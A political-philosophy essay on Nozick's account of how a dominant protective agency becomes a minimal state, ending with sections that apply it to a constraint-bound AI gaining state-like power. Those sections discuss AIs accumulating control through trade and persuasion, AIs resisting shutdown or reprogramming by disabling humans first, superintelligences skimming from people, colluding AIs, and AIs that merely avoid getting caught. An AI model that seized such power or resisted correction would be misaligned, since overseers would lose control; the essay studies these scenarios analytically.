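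Nozick and McMahan would thus both insist on compensating the boy, but they might disagree about whether anyone may lock him up. McMahan stipulates that the boy could be fully rational. If he is also able to decide against killing, Nozick's principle forbids detaining him despite the 99 percent risk, which many people will find hard to accept. The principle is much easier to accept for a growing protective agency, because nobody has anything like a genetic test for predicting what its managers will do. McMahan notes that predictions about organisations are especially unreliable because many people with conflicting aims influence the outcome.

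A rule that allowed force against dangerous capacity would also be hard to apply consistently. McMahan observes that the United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by pointing to weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and threatening rhetoric, and that critics immediately said the same things about the United States. Agencies would constantly face this problem, because any agency strong enough to attack another out of fear is probably strong enough for the other to fear. Each would have a reason to strike first and could cite the rule as justification. The strongest would usually win, so the rule would tend to create a dominant agency through violence, even though it was meant to prevent one.

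Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, challenges Nozick's more basic assumption that each risky act can be judged in isolation, as something one person does to another. He objects that people normally bear risks from many others at once and impose risks themselves. His examples are driving and pollution, but the objection also fits joining an agency, since no single customer makes the agency dangerous. Rabinowitz would have public rules limit the total risk, and would probably use democratic procedures to decide who makes the rules. Such rules might allow a community to cap an agency's size, but the community would need an authority entitled to bind people who had not consented to it, and the anarchist denies that there can be one.

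Nozick leaves open the possibility that rights may give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror" (p. 30), and in a note Rabinowitz also wonders whether an anarchist could use this exception. An anarchist who believed that every state eventually becomes monstrous could claim that the exception lets him stop one from forming. He would need to show that catastrophe was likely and that force would prevent it. Even then, he would be attacking customers who had done nothing except buy protection.

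### Refusing to join

People who fear a state may still refuse to help create one. Nozick asks whether a population of anarchists who understood where the process led might all decide not to hire protection (pp. 130–131). He thinks they would find it hard to hold out, because each person would see that joining was in his own interest, more so as others joined, and that his choice would not determine whether a state arose. Some people would refuse anyway, such as pacifists, misanthropes and members of religions that forbid buying protection. Nozick therefore limits his prediction to rational people who are willing to use force in self-defence and to cooperate with and hire others.

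The anarchists could also sign a contract in which each promised not to join an agency. This would violate nobody's rights and would give the others a valid claim against anyone who broke his promise, but it would not bind people who refused to sign. If someone signed and then joined an agency, the agency would protect him when the others came to enforce the contract, so the others would have to organise a force of their own.

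## Whether a permissible origin makes the agency's power legitimate

Suppose that nobody stopped the agency and that every step on its way to dominance was permissible. It now judges nearly every dispute in the territory. Three claims about it are easy to confuse:

- A state could arise without anyone violating a right.
- A state that exists today is justified in doing what it does.
- The people who live under a state owe it obedience.

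### Permission, justification and obedience

If Nozick's history works, it shows that a state could arise permissibly, which is all he needs against the anarchist. The philosopher Ralf Bader, in his introduction *Robert Nozick* (2010), thinks a full justification must also show that the state is good. But Nozick joins his justifying grounds with "or" (p. 5), so a permissible history would be enough by itself.

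Bader's view seems better, because something can come about without wrongdoing and still be a misfortune. Two people who each join an agency may end up with 5 each, when they would have had 7 each if neither had joined. The political philosopher David Miller, whom Bader quotes, similarly argues that each person may have reason to join the largest agency, although people together have no reason to welcome its dominance.

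The Lockean philosopher A. John Simmons separates justification from legitimacy. Justifying a state means showing that having it is morally acceptable and better than having none. On his account, a state is legitimate if it has the exclusive right to impose and enforce duties on particular people, and he thinks only those people's actual consent can give it that right. Similarly, a gym may be well run and good for the neighbourhood, but it has no right to bill someone who never joined.

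Nozick's agency has no right to impose duties on the independents by giving them orders. Its clients have bought policies and owe whatever they agreed to, but the independents have agreed to nothing. An independent must not punish people on the evidence of tea leaves, because doing so is wrong whether or not the agency exists. If the agency bans a method that is reliable enough, he does no wrong by using it, although the agency will punish him.

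Nozick tries to give the agency a little more than this (pp. 139–140). If people jointly, rather than individually, hold the right to punish, an agency that almost everyone has authorised has the greatest entitlement to use it. But that entitlement is not exclusive, and it covers only punishment.

In an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, Mack compares the agency with one of two people who notice a $20 note on the pavement. Both are free to take it, the quicker one does, and the other has no grounds for complaint. In a footnote he wonders whether the agency is more like someone who pushes the other person aside to reach the note. Even in the first comparison, the quicker person gains $20 but no authority over the slower one.

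### What the invisible hand explains

An invisible-hand explanation accounts for something that looks designed without referring to anyone's intention to produce it (p. 19). One of Nozick's examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation (p. 20). People who want only 55 percent of their neighbourhood to belong to their own group, and who move to get this, can produce extreme segregation that none of them wanted. Nozick calls the opposite a hidden-hand explanation, which traces apparently unconnected facts to somebody's plan, as conspiracy theories do.

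He describes two mechanisms that can produce a pattern in this way (pp. 21–22). A filter removes whatever does not fit the pattern. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its surroundings and so changes the surroundings of its neighbours. His account of the state uses both. Associations that refuse to judge quarrels between their members break up, which filters out all but those with a procedure for judging. Customers who move to the larger agency make it more attractive to others, which is an equilibrium process.

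Nozick prefers such explanations because they assume less. If people set up a state because they want one, the explanation already contains the idea of a state. According to Bader, this is why Nozick does not rely on a social contract, even though he would accept a state founded on everyone's explicit consent.

Nozick (pp. 118–119) describes a state as an institution that has the right to enforce rights and to prohibit dangerous private enforcement, and that is in effect the only one in its territory able to use this right. He claims that the invisible hand explains only why a single agency can use the right, not the right itself, which everyone in the state of nature already has. The process therefore explains the agency's power but adds nothing to its moral claims. The lack of a plan is no reason to think the agency acts rightly, since the segregation in Schelling's model is also unplanned.

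### Lind's two objections

Lind, in *The Failure of Nozick's Invisible-Hand Justification of the Political State*, doubts that the same people could take part in every step of Nozick's account. People turn to protectors because they judge their own cases unfairly and start feuds, yet Nozick relies on them generally acting as they ought when the agency has to compensate the independents. Lind thinks that truly moral people would have little need of agencies and would stay in the state of nature, while people as quarrelsome as those in Nozick's feuds would never pay compensation once they held all the power.

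These are not the only possibilities. Honest people can misjudge their own quarrels, and a few wrongdoers are enough to make protection worth buying. If 1 percent of 10,000 people each stole something once a month, there would be 1,200 thefts a year. But a narrower version of the objection still holds. When the agency works out what it owes the independents, it judges its own case, so the bias that starts the feuds should lead it to underestimate its debts, even if it intends to pay them.

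Lind's other objection is that the agency ends up with more rights than its clients gave it. He says that neither a powerful individual nor a small association could stop others from enforcing their rights just by promising to compensate them, so the dominant agency cannot either. Nozick would reply that any individual may do this to someone whose method is unreliable, so the objection comes down to the earlier disputes about procedural rights and compensation.

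But if, as Nozick replies to Lind, the agency has only the rights that any individual has, people have no more duty to obey it than to obey any individual who is acting correctly. Giving the agency a special right to obedience would make it legitimate in Simmons's sense, but Lind and the anarchists could then ask where that extra right came from.

### A founder who plans the outcome

Nozick's agency bans the independents' methods deliberately, but without aiming to become a state. Suppose instead that a founder sets up a firm intending from the first day to gain a monopoly of force. But he sells honest policies, bans only methods that really are unreliable, and pays whatever compensation he owes.

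This history is no longer an invisible-hand explanation, because the founder intends to create a state. It loses the explanatory merit that Nozick prizes, but it still involves no violation of rights, since side constraints don't restrict the founder's goals. Nozick's principle about later decisions gives the same result. Others may stop a harmless act if it is a planned step toward a wrong, but a minimal state that pays its debts is not a wrong. If the founder plans to plunder the territory once he controls it, his first sale is already part of a wrong, and others may stop him if they can discover his plan.

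Intention matters more when the agency imposes its ban. The agency differed from a protection racket because its clients' safety gave it a reason for the ban apart from selling policies. A founder who bans a method only to get the independents' business does not have this reason. Outsiders may be unable to tell his motive, but the two motives favour different bans. Suppose his own method convicts 5 percent of the innocent people accused and a rival's convicts 8 percent. If he cares about his clients' safety, he may accept a limit of 10 percent, but if he wants a monopoly, he has a reason to lower it to 6 so that the rival's method is banned.

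### A history that never happened

Rothbard argues in Mises Daily that every state whose origins are known began in violence and conquest, so Nozick's story cannot justify any existing state, even one that later became minimal. He says Nozick should, on his own grounds, join the anarchists in calling for the abolition of all existing states, and then wait to see whether the invisible hand produces a new one.

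Nozick had claimed that a false story of origins can still be enlightening (pp. 7–9). He borrows the idea of a potential explanation from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who supervised his doctorate. A potential explanation is one that would be correct if everything mentioned in it were true and had operated. Nozick lists three ways in which it may fail to be the actual explanation:

- It may rely on a false general law. His account of the state would fail in this way if customers do not in fact gather in one agency.
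- It may start from a false condition. It would fail in this way if people had never lived without a government while mostly respecting one another's rights.
- Its laws and starting conditions may be true, but some other process may have produced the result first. An invading king might impose his rule while customers were still moving to the largest agency.

Nozick thinks an explanation of the last kind serves his purposes "almost perfectly", and that the others can be illuminating too. This is reasonable if the aim is understanding, since knowing how a monopoly of force could grow out of ordinary purchases helps us understand such monopolies, even if every real one began with an army. But Rothbard's complaint is about justification, and an explanation can help people understand the state without justifying any particular state. Miller says that to claim only that a state could have arisen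 in this way is "to say very little".

Bader defends Nozick by arguing that a hypothetical history is more relevant the closer it is to what really happened. He thinks the invisible-hand story is closer to real history than a social contract is. That may be true of places where people went to a local strongman for protection. It is hard to believe of places where the strongman conquered them, because conquest is about as different from buying protection as it is from agreeing to a social contract.

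Jeffrey Paul (1979) doubts that origins matter so much. In his example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some aggressive people seize a coercive apparatus that others have built over many years of murder and plunder. They then adopt libertarian principles and, as quickly as they can, begin to use the apparatus to protect rights by permissible means. Our judgment of this state should depend mainly on how it behaves now.

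Mack's encyclopedia entry presents this as a problem for Nozick, but Nozick largely agrees with Paul in his remarks on hypothetical histories (pp. 293–294). If an institution contains no rights beyond those individuals already have, Nozick is willing to let it continue despite its unjust origin, while people correct the particular injustices that remain. He also says that a society is just if its actual history is just. That history includes what happens after the founding, so an agency that arose justly but began robbing people last year no longer has a just history.

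Bader has since given the hypothetical history another use, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Correcting an economic injustice means moving toward the holdings people would have had if nobody had violated their rights. If someone stole a field that its owner would have left to his daughter, the daughter should now have it. Bader thinks political injustice works the same way. Existing states are partly the product of violations, so justice requires people to change them into whatever would have arisen without violations, which is a minimal state if Nozick is right.

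This is an ingenious answer to Rothbard, because it makes the unjust origins of real states a reason to apply Nozick's story to them. But it depends on Nozick's stronger claim, that a minimal state *would* have arisen. If Warren is right that several agencies would probably have lasted, Bader's principle would require people to replace existing states with competing agencies, which is roughly what Rothbard wanted. The principle also gives the present government a goal but no right to rule in the meantime.

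### Demoktesis

Nozick tests his own method in chapter 9 by asking whether a more extensive state could also grow out of a minimal one by legitimate steps (pp. 276–290). He begins with people who want more money and decide to sell shares in themselves. Each of them divides his rights over himself into many separate rights and offers some of them for sale. Buyers can acquire a say in his occupation, the drugs he takes, the countries whose goods he buys, how he spends his income, or whether he fights in a war.

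At first people buy these shares as a joke. Then some sellers find that one person or a small group has bought nearly all the rights they put up for sale. These sellers feel oppressed, but Nozick says their situation is not unjust because every sale was voluntary. Later sellers try to avoid this situation by limiting how many shares in them any one buyer may hold. Ownership spreads, and eventually almost everyone has sold off rights in himself, keeping one share in each right.

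The owners now have to hold endless meetings, one about one person's hairstyle and another about someone else's. They try combining meetings, but this does not help enough. Finally everyone attends a convention, and after three days of trading each person owns one share in each right over every person, including himself. From then on a single meeting can make general rules for everybody, with one vote for each shareholder. Because the crowd would be too large, only people who hold at least 100,000 votes, mostly as proxies for others, may attend.

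Young people join by an exchange that looks fair. Suppose that 9,700 shareholders remain after the latest deaths and that 300 people come of age. The corporation splits the old shares so that there are 10,000, and sells the 300 new ones to the newcomers. Each newcomer signs over the whole of himself and receives a ten-thousandth of each of 10,000 people. These fractions add up to one whole person, so he ends up with as much ownership as he gave up. But he used to make all the decisions about his own life, and now he has only one vote in 10,000 on them.

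A few young people refuse to sign. The others tell them they may leave, though no settlement on Mars has lasted more than six months. When the refusers propose to buy land and live on it independently, they learn that the corporation's original rules forbid any land from seceding. Nozick calls the system "demoktesis", meaning ownership of the people, and points out that it is recognisably a modern democratic state.

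Nozick follows it with the Tale of the Slave (pp. 290–292). A cruel master gradually becomes kinder, lets his slaves work for wages in return for a share of their earnings, and finally lets 10,000 of them vote on how everyone is to live. They later let the one remaining slave vote too, but his vote decides the matter only when the others are tied. Nozick asks at which point this man stopped being a slave.

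### Whether Nozick can reject one history and keep the other

Demoktesis looks like a problem for Nozick. He defends the minimal state by describing how it could arise without violating anyone's rights, but he also describes such a history for a far more powerful state that he thinks is unjustified. He needs to explain why this kind of history should count for one state and not the other.

His reason is that demoktesis arises only if people agree to give up rights over themselves (pp. 293–294). If an actual person would not agree, other people's imagined agreement cannot justify limiting his rights, and the arrangement is unjust to him unless some other history can justify it. The minimal state, by contrast, is supposed to arise without anyone agreeing to it as a state or giving up rights to create it. It has no powers over people that individuals lacked in the state of nature. Nozick adds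 that a just process improves our opinion of an institution less if only despicable people would have carried it out.

This is a good distinction. The corporation treats the dissenting young people as if they had signed, whereas an independent may stay where he is, keep his money and refuse every policy the agency offers. The agency stops him only from using methods that, on Nozick's account, he had no right to use.

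That last clause matters most, because the independent did not consent either. If Mack is right that the agency crosses one of the independent's real rights and only compensates him for it, then the minimal state also limits the rights of someone who would not have agreed to this, and it fails the test that Nozick applies to demoktesis. Nozick can reject demoktesis without weakening his own case only if his argument about unreliable methods succeeds.

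A related difficulty concerns the agency's clients, who pay because they bought policies from it. People who live under a real state have mostly bought nothing, so a government that became minimal tomorrow could not charge them on the ground that they would have been customers in Nozick's story. It would have to offer its services for sale and let people refuse them.

The distinction also limits what the imagined history can justify. If an unjustly founded state may continue because it contains only rights that individuals have, and a justly founded demoktesis would not justify a similar state in the actual world, then an institution's contents matter more than its imagined origin. The imagined history still shows that an agency can rule in practice without claiming special rights, which is enough to answer the anarchist who thinks this impossible. But it does much less to justify an existing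 state than a reader might expect from the length of Part I.

Rothbard's view of ownership gives a shorter argument against demoktesis. He holds that a person can transfer ownership of things but not of his own will and body, so the first sale of a right over oneself would not bind the seller. He uses this principle to argue that even a state with an immaculate origin could not bind people now living. The objection fails against Nozick's agency, because the agency's clients buy a service and do not surrender themselves. It works much better against the demoktesis corporation, where people sell rights over themselves. Nozick could not use it in chapter 9 without giving up his view that people may sell such rights, although Bader reports that he later came to see symbolic value in outlawing voluntary slavery.

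### Clients, shareholders and executives

Under demoktesis each person has at least one vote in 10,000, while a client of Nozick's minimal state has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the agency as a business with executives, a board of directors, shareholders and clients. It has no rulers, legislature or elections, and it owns assets rather than governing a territory. Mack's anniversary essay adds that it has organisational rules but no constitution or separation of powers. He thinks Nozick would have been pleased to make statehood seem less romantic.

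Competition normally restrains a business, but a dominant protective agency faces little. Mack argues that enough competition to keep its prices low and its quality high would be too much for the agency to count as a state. In the earlier illustration, exclusion from the dominant agency's court costs each client of a small rival about $180 a year, so the agency could charge up to that much more than the rival before a client would save money by leaving. With 9,500 clients, it could collect up to $1.71 million a year extra for its shareholders without violating anyone's rights.

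The agency also helps decide who its competitors are. On Mack's reading, it may require other agencies to open their procedures to inspection, and may forbid those it considers too risky. An agency that accepts this becomes something like a subordinate branch. Mack thinks judging whether a competitor may enter the market is a political power, and that the agency will probably use it to its own economic advantage. An ordinary firm has no such power over its competitors.

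Mack suggests that an agency might promise constitution-like limits on its conduct to attract customers. Such promises would work best early on, when customers could leave for another agency if it broke them. Once the agency is dominant, only its own court can effectively enforce them, which puts the agency in the position of Locke's absolute monarch.

Clients could also buy shares, and if enough did, they could replace the executives. But shares go to whoever will pay for them, and shareholders who are not clients have little reason to vote for lower prices. Nozick's account does not limit how many shares one person may own. A single buyer could acquire a majority from willing sellers and then choose who decides which uses of force the agency will allow. Each sale would be voluntary, and the clients would have no say in any of them.

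## A constraint-bound AI as the dominant protective agency

Nobody seems to have published an application of Nozick's argument to artificial intelligence, so the comparison below takes its steps from Nozick and its premises about AI from work that mostly addresses other questions. It replaces the agency with a constraint-bound AI, an AI system that pursues goals but never takes an action its moral constraints forbid. The question is whether such a system could come to hold state-like power, the ability to decide, for nearly everyone in a territory, which uses of force to allow.

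Perfect compliance is an idealisation. Engineers build safe limits into an elevator's machinery, but Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, points out that safety training only changes how likely a language model is to act in one way rather than another. The unauthorized actions by AI agents that developers disclosed in 2026 cast further doubt on perfect compliance. It is still worth assuming, because doing so grants safety researchers a success they have not yet had. If an AI could end up ruling a territory without ever breaking its constraints, preventing that outcome would depend largely on what the constraints forbid.

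### Why clients would choose the AI

Nozick's customers move to the agency that protects them best, and each departure makes the weaker agency's protection worth less (p. 17). In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition to shift work toward AIs in much the same way. He thinks AIs will become cheaper, more efficient and more reliable than human workers, and that companies and countries that hold back from using them "will simply be outcompeted." If that is true of guarding, detection and judging, an AI agency will win clients without acting against its rivals.

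If customers could verify that a constraint against breaking contracts worked, the AI could also credibly promise them a low price, which human protectors cannot do. The lords in Konrad and Skaperdas's model, for example, could not credibly promise a low tribute.

If an AI agency charged little enough, very few people might remain independent. In the earlier illustration, an independent saved about $50 a year by joining an agency. If the fee fell from $150 to $30, he would save about $170, and only someone who highly valued judging his own case would stay out. Gordon objected in Mises Wire that the cascade of customers has no natural stopping point, and an AI makes his objection more pressing. If everyone joined, the AI would decide every use of force with the consent of everyone it governed, and there would be no independents left whose private enforcement it could ban.

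Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, proposes that advanced AI use neither force nor fraud, and that any exchange both sides choose count as moral. Developers would store this rule on a distributed ledger, a database that many computers share so that no single party can alter it. Carlson concedes that an AI under this rule could still gain "increasing and unlimited control over resources via market transactions" by convincing enough people that they would benefit. This is close to Nozick's second step, with resources in place of protection.

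Carlson also admits that a ban on fraud does not deal with an AI so persuasive that it doesn't need to lie. This is a serious problem for Nozick's argument, because the agency's growth is innocent only if its clients choose freely. Carlson suggests that an AI with a deep knowledge of human psychology could also offer people better choices. That may be true, but it does not help a person whom the AI persuades to make a bad choice.

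### How accuracy widens the power to forbid

Nozick requires people to tolerate methods of judging guilt that are in the neighbourhood of their own (p. 98), but he does not say how close a method must be. If an agency can forbid any method much worse than its own, it can forbid more methods each time its own improves.

An AI might become very good at judging whether an act violated somebody's rights. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) suggests that AI systems could learn from thousands of cases to estimate whether a court would find a violation. An AI could predict courts well without being more accurate than they are, but one that could examine far more evidence than any judge has time for might manage both.

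As an invented example, suppose that a careful human court convicts 5 percent of the innocent people it tries. The neighbourhood might be a ratio, so that an agency tolerates any method with up to twice its own error rate, or a fixed gap, so that it tolerates any method up to five percentage points worse than its own.

| Agency's own error rate | Highest rate it tolerates under the ratio | Highest rate it tolerates under the gap |
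|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 4% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

Under the ratio, the agency may ban the human court once the agency's own error rate falls below 2.5 percent. An AI with a rate of 0.1 percent could ban nearly every method that people could run without it. Under the gap, the human court always passes, but an independent who convicts 20 percent of innocent people fails in every row. The gap seems closer to what an accused person cares about, since going from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent triples his risk but makes little difference to him.

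But Nozick's principle about knowledge, which requires a punisher to judge from the best feasible position (pp. 106–107), supports the AI. If the AI will judge any case for a small fee, a human court that decides alone is no longer in the best feasible position, whatever its error rate. The court loses its permission to punish because a better judge is now available, even though the court is no worse than before.

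The AI would still have to show the accused that its method is reliable and fair (p. 102). To show with 95 percent confidence that it convicts fewer than one innocent person in 1,000, testers would have to give it about 3,000 cases in which they knew the accused was innocent, and it would have to acquit in all of them. They could use staged cases if these were enough like real ones. Fairness is harder to show, because someone may reasonably think it unfair to be punished on the basis of reasoning that no person can follow, even if the reasoning is nearly always right. Accuracy that nobody can check would not give the AI the right to forbid anything, though it might still have the power to do so.

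An independent could keep his right to punish by first buying a verdict from the AI. His method would then be as reliable as the agency's, so the agency would have no grounds to stop him. People might therefore continue to enforce their own rights, but the AI would decide when they could do so. This would give it state-like power even if it never employed any guards.

### Cheap compensation and a foreseen result

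In the earlier illustration, the agency owed $180 toward a $300 policy to an independent who used to spend $120 a year on protecting himself. If an AI cut the cost of the policy to $30, he could pay for it out of the $120 he saved, and the agency would owe him nothing. It would owe $30 to an independent who had spent only time and effort on protecting himself and had no money to spare. Even if that were true of all 500 independents, the agency would owe $15,000 in total, or about $1.60 per client instead of about $9.

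At that price, few clients would leave, so Childs's spiral of rising prices would hardly begin. The AI would also in one respect suit Nozick's argument better than any firm run by people. Nozick admitted that the people running an agency might impose the ban and then not pay compensation (p. 119). The AI would pay, because a ban without compensation would violate its constraints.

The amount of compensation is still a problem because Nozick has no theory of what counts as a disadvantage. An AI cannot comply with that part of the rule until somebody supplies one, and whoever does so decides how much the independents get.

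Bajgar and Horenovsky assume in places that future AI systems will be good at predicting the effects of their actions. Such a system could foresee from its first sale that it would become a state. If it also aimed to become one, its rise would have no invisible-hand explanation. But its foresight and aim would not make any of its steps a violation or give outsiders grounds to stop it, just as they would not for the human founder who plans his monopoly.

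Outsiders would also lose a way of detecting the plan. A human founder might reveal it by setting too strict a limit on other people's methods. An AI that used the ratio would not need to do this, because a limit honestly based on its own accuracy would already exclude its human rivals.

### Which constraints stop the process

Nozick's version of the constraints lets the AI pass through every step, as long as it pays the compensation it owes.

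An AI bound by Rothbard's rule in Mises Daily, which allows force only against overt aggression, could sell policies to almost everyone. It could not forbid an enforcement method merely for being risky, and it would have to stand aside when an independent punished a guilty client. The process would therefore stop before the ban on risky methods, leaving a dominant agency without a monopoly.

That conclusion depends on the AI being uncertain who is guilty. If it always knew, Rothbard's rule would let it defend every innocent client and oblige it to let every guilty one be punished. It would then control punishment about as completely as a state does, without banning any method. But suppose the AI was very accurate and still sometimes erred. If it intervened in 1,000 punishments a year and was right 99.9 percent of the time, it would wrong one person a year on average. An AI that must never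 use force against someone who has violated no right could not take that chance, so it could not defend its clients in any doubtful case. Many of them would prefer a less scrupulous protector, and the AI might never become dominant.

Bajgar and Horenovsky try to avoid this kind of paralysis. They propose that AI systems pursue their goals within the constraints of negative human rights, which protect people from interference and do not entitle them to services. To handle risk, they assign violations a very high but finite penalty, which the system can include in an ordinary expected value calculation. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 units. An act with a 0.1 percent chance of violating a right then has an expected penalty of one unit, and the system does it if the benefit is larger. But by the same arithmetic, the system would commit a certain violation for a benefit of 1,001 units. Bajgar and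 Horenovsky also say that AI systems should never be allowed to violate human rights in pursuit of their goals. A finite penalty cannot guarantee that, because the system weighs it against benefits instead of treating the right as a side constraint.

Another part of their proposal is better at stopping the process. They define an act as according with human rights if a particular system of courts would judge that it does. An AI bound by this definition could not rule that those courts were too unreliable, however accurate it became, because their judgments settle what it may do. This protection would not work in a state of nature, because it depends on courts and an international convention that exist before the AI does.

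| Constraint | Growth through sales | Ban on unreliable methods | Where the process ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick: others may ban a risky act if they compensate for the disadvantage | Permitted | Permitted | Minimal state |
| Rothbard: no force except against an aggressor | Permitted | Forbidden | Dominant agency without a monopoly |
| Carlson: no force or fraud | Permitted | Forbidden, unless the AI does police work | Possibly unlimited resources gained by trade |
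| Bajgar and Horenovsky: nothing that the courts would judge a violation | Permitted | Up to the courts | Wherever the courts stop it |

Carlson's row includes a large exception for police and military AI, which Carlson says will need modified versions of the rule against force. Bajgar and Horenovsky likewise confine their proposal to civilian uses and set security aside as a more complicated case. A protective agency provides security, so both proposals leave open the most important question about it, which is when it may use force on people who are not its clients.

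All four constraints permit growth through sales. If everyone joined willingly, Rothbard's rule would have nothing to block. A constraint on size would take effect earlier. For example, the AI might have to turn away new clients once it served half the territory. Refusing a customer violates nobody's rights, so the AI could obey this constraint along with any of the others. However, the people it turned away would have to make do with worse protection.

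### Whether an AI can hold the right to enforce

Nozick's protective agencies have no rights of their own and can enforce only what people have authorised them to enforce (p. 89). They need no other rights to grow or to resist unreliable methods on their clients' behalf, and neither would an AI with the same limits. Delegation does affect who holds the power, because the clients authorise whoever controls the AI. Under present law, AI systems belong to the companies that make them.

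*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) proposes giving AIs some rights of their own. Salib and Goldstein argue that companies will want to switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from theirs, and that the AI will want to prevent this. Each side then does best by disabling the other first, even though open conflict would leave both much worse off than peace. The payoffs of the earlier cartel game can illustrate this prisoner's dilemma. Peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 4 to the attacker and 1 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 2 to each.

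They think that a right not to be shut down would not solve the problem, since humans could not credibly promise to honour it as AIs became more capable. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Suppose that such trade is worth 1 a year to each side while peace lasts, and that each values next year's gains 90 percent as much as this year's. The trade is then worth 10 in all, which makes peace worth 13, while a surprise attack is still worth 4, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Mutual attack remains stable too, because a side that expects an attack gets 2 by attacking and 1 by staying peaceful.

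The argument depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect this to remain true for longer than many people think, because even an AI that is better at everything may gain by leaving some work to humans and concentrating on what it does best. They don't claim that these rights would prevent every catastrophic conflict.

None of these rights is a right to punish. Under their proposal, an AI could sue a thief, but a court would have to enforce the judgment. The proposal therefore assumes the state that Nozick's argument is supposed to produce. It also places no limit on how much an AI may buy. Salib and Goldstein note that humans and AIs could not sign a contract not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. A contract that limited a dominant agency would have a similar defect, because only the agency's own court could enforce it.

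In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs with property would come to rely on the property system and would not undermine it by robbing or killing humans. Part of the argument is that an AI might fear becoming the next victim, which is more persuasive when there are many AIs of similar strength. An AI that alone enforced property rights could take from humans without endangering its own property, so its constraints would have to stop it from doing so.

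*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the opposite view and recommends putting off the question of AI rights, because AI populations with rights could grow explosively, like a new nation-state that soon outnumbered humans. If each AI were also entitled to protection or a vote, AIs could gain control through their numbers, without having to outperform a human court. This route to power does not depend on any step in Nozick's argument.

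### Whether clients could leave

A client who dislikes the AI may cancel his policy, and the AI's constraints forbid stopping him. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models how much the ability to leave protects people. The superintelligence in his model has no moral constraints and no concern for human welfare. It wants a resource that humans own, such as zinc, which it can steal or trade for, and it trades if governments can credibly punish theft.

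Thompson then makes it too strong to punish but gives it rivals. If it steals everything, people move their production to a rival's territory. It can avoid this by "skimming", which means taking little enough that people stay. Let *S* be the gain from taking everything in one year, *T* the yearly gain from skimming, and *s* the smaller yearly gain after people have left. If δ is the weight it gives to next year's gains compared with this year's, it skims as long as

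δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 10, *T* = 4 and *s* = 1, it skims if it values next year's gains at least two-thirds as much as this year's.

When people cannot leave, perhaps because there is only one superintelligence or because several have colluded, Thompson's model gives the same condition for a different reason. A monopolist that takes everything leaves people with little reason to produce, so a patient one, like a rational autocrat, taxes them at a rate they can tolerate. Thompson warns that giving AIs short-term goals to make them less power-seeking may make this restraint less likely.

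His bleakest case is a superintelligence that has only one chance to take from people. They can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, and by asking for payment before they produce more. On his account, the worst outcome occurs only if the superintelligence is short-sighted and people can neither credibly sanction it nor leave.

A constraint-bound AI would rule out stealing, skimming and taxing before it compared outcomes, which would leave it with trade. In Thompson's ranking, a superintelligence too strong to punish gains less from trade than from any of the other three. The constraint, rather than sanctions or patience, would therefore keep the AI trading, and the AI would gain less as a result. But his model assumes that the superintelligence pays the market price, and a dominant agency largely sets its own price. In the earlier illustration,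 it could overcharge each client by up to $180 a year. Thompson calls taxation theft because people get nothing in return. The agency's clients would get protection, but they might still pay nearly as much as they would under the autocrat.

Leaving also works badly when clients do it one at a time. In the same illustration, a client who moved to a small rival would pay $190 a year for outside disputes instead of $10. If half the population left together, each would pay $100, and the cost would fall back to $10 only if nearly everybody left. Carlson proposes petitions, recorded on the ledger, that would automatically deny technology to an AI that misbehaved. Clients could use the same device to promise to leave once enough others had promised. An AI that never broke its constraints would not trigger a petition against misbehaviour, so the signatories would have to cite its size or prices instead.

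People who left could go back to human courts for disputes among themselves. The encyclopedia article *Minimal State* explains that Nozick's agency does not forbid other agencies from using risky procedures on their own clients. The AI would still control what those courts did to anyone who had stayed, which would discourage people from leaving until many others had.

### Whether several AIs would check one another

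Writers on AI disagree about whether many competing systems are safer than one. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, described his politics as somewhat libertarian but rejected a libertarian approach to powerful AI. He thought it would lead to competition among AI systems that might endanger humans, and that safety constraints on those systems would be hard to enforce. Carlson prefers competition. The ledger rules Carlson proposes do not by themselves deal with a single AI that becomes overwhelmingly powerful, so Carlson would fill each generation with many AIs, perhaps 500, which compete for one another's agreement before any of them can unlock the next generation's technology.

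In 2023 Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, discussed an arrangement in which AIs would delegate power to an "AI Leviathan" in return for protection. The name comes from Hobbes, but this exchange makes the arrangement closer to Nozick's federation of agencies. Hendrycks recognised that the arrangement could concentrate power and that its members could collude.

Sekatskaya expects that AIs with secure rights under a social contract will not need to seek hegemony over one another. That may well reduce the danger of war between them. But Nozick's agency becomes dominant without seeking hegemony, so an AI might still become dominant without that motive.

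Accuracy also makes several AI agencies behave more like one. If two human courts each convict 5 percent of innocent defendants, they can reach different verdicts on up to 10 percent of them. Two AIs with error rates of 0.1 percent can differ on at most 0.2 percent. The AIs would seldom have a dispute, and Essential Scholars (2023), summarising Nozick's argument, says that protective firms that always agreed would probably merge for efficiency. Even if the AIs stayed separate and competed on price, they would all forbid human courts on the same grounds, so a client could not switch to an agency that allowed jury trials.

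Competition may also favor AIs with weaker constraints. Hendrycks argues that an AI told never to break the law will generally lose to one told not to get caught, because the second has more options. Thompson's ranking supports this, since an AI that may only trade has less to reinvest than one that skims. Customers who could tell the two apart might prefer the scrupulous AI for their own protection, but they might equally hire the other to deal with outsiders, as some of Nozick's customers would hire an outlaw agency.

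## An AI developer as a seller of protection

AI developers already sell something close to protection, although no AI system runs a protective agency today. Their customers use AI models to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, and the developers decide who gets the strongest models. Cyber defence is therefore the best existing case for examining how closely an AI developer, run by people rather than by its AI, resembles Nozick's agency.

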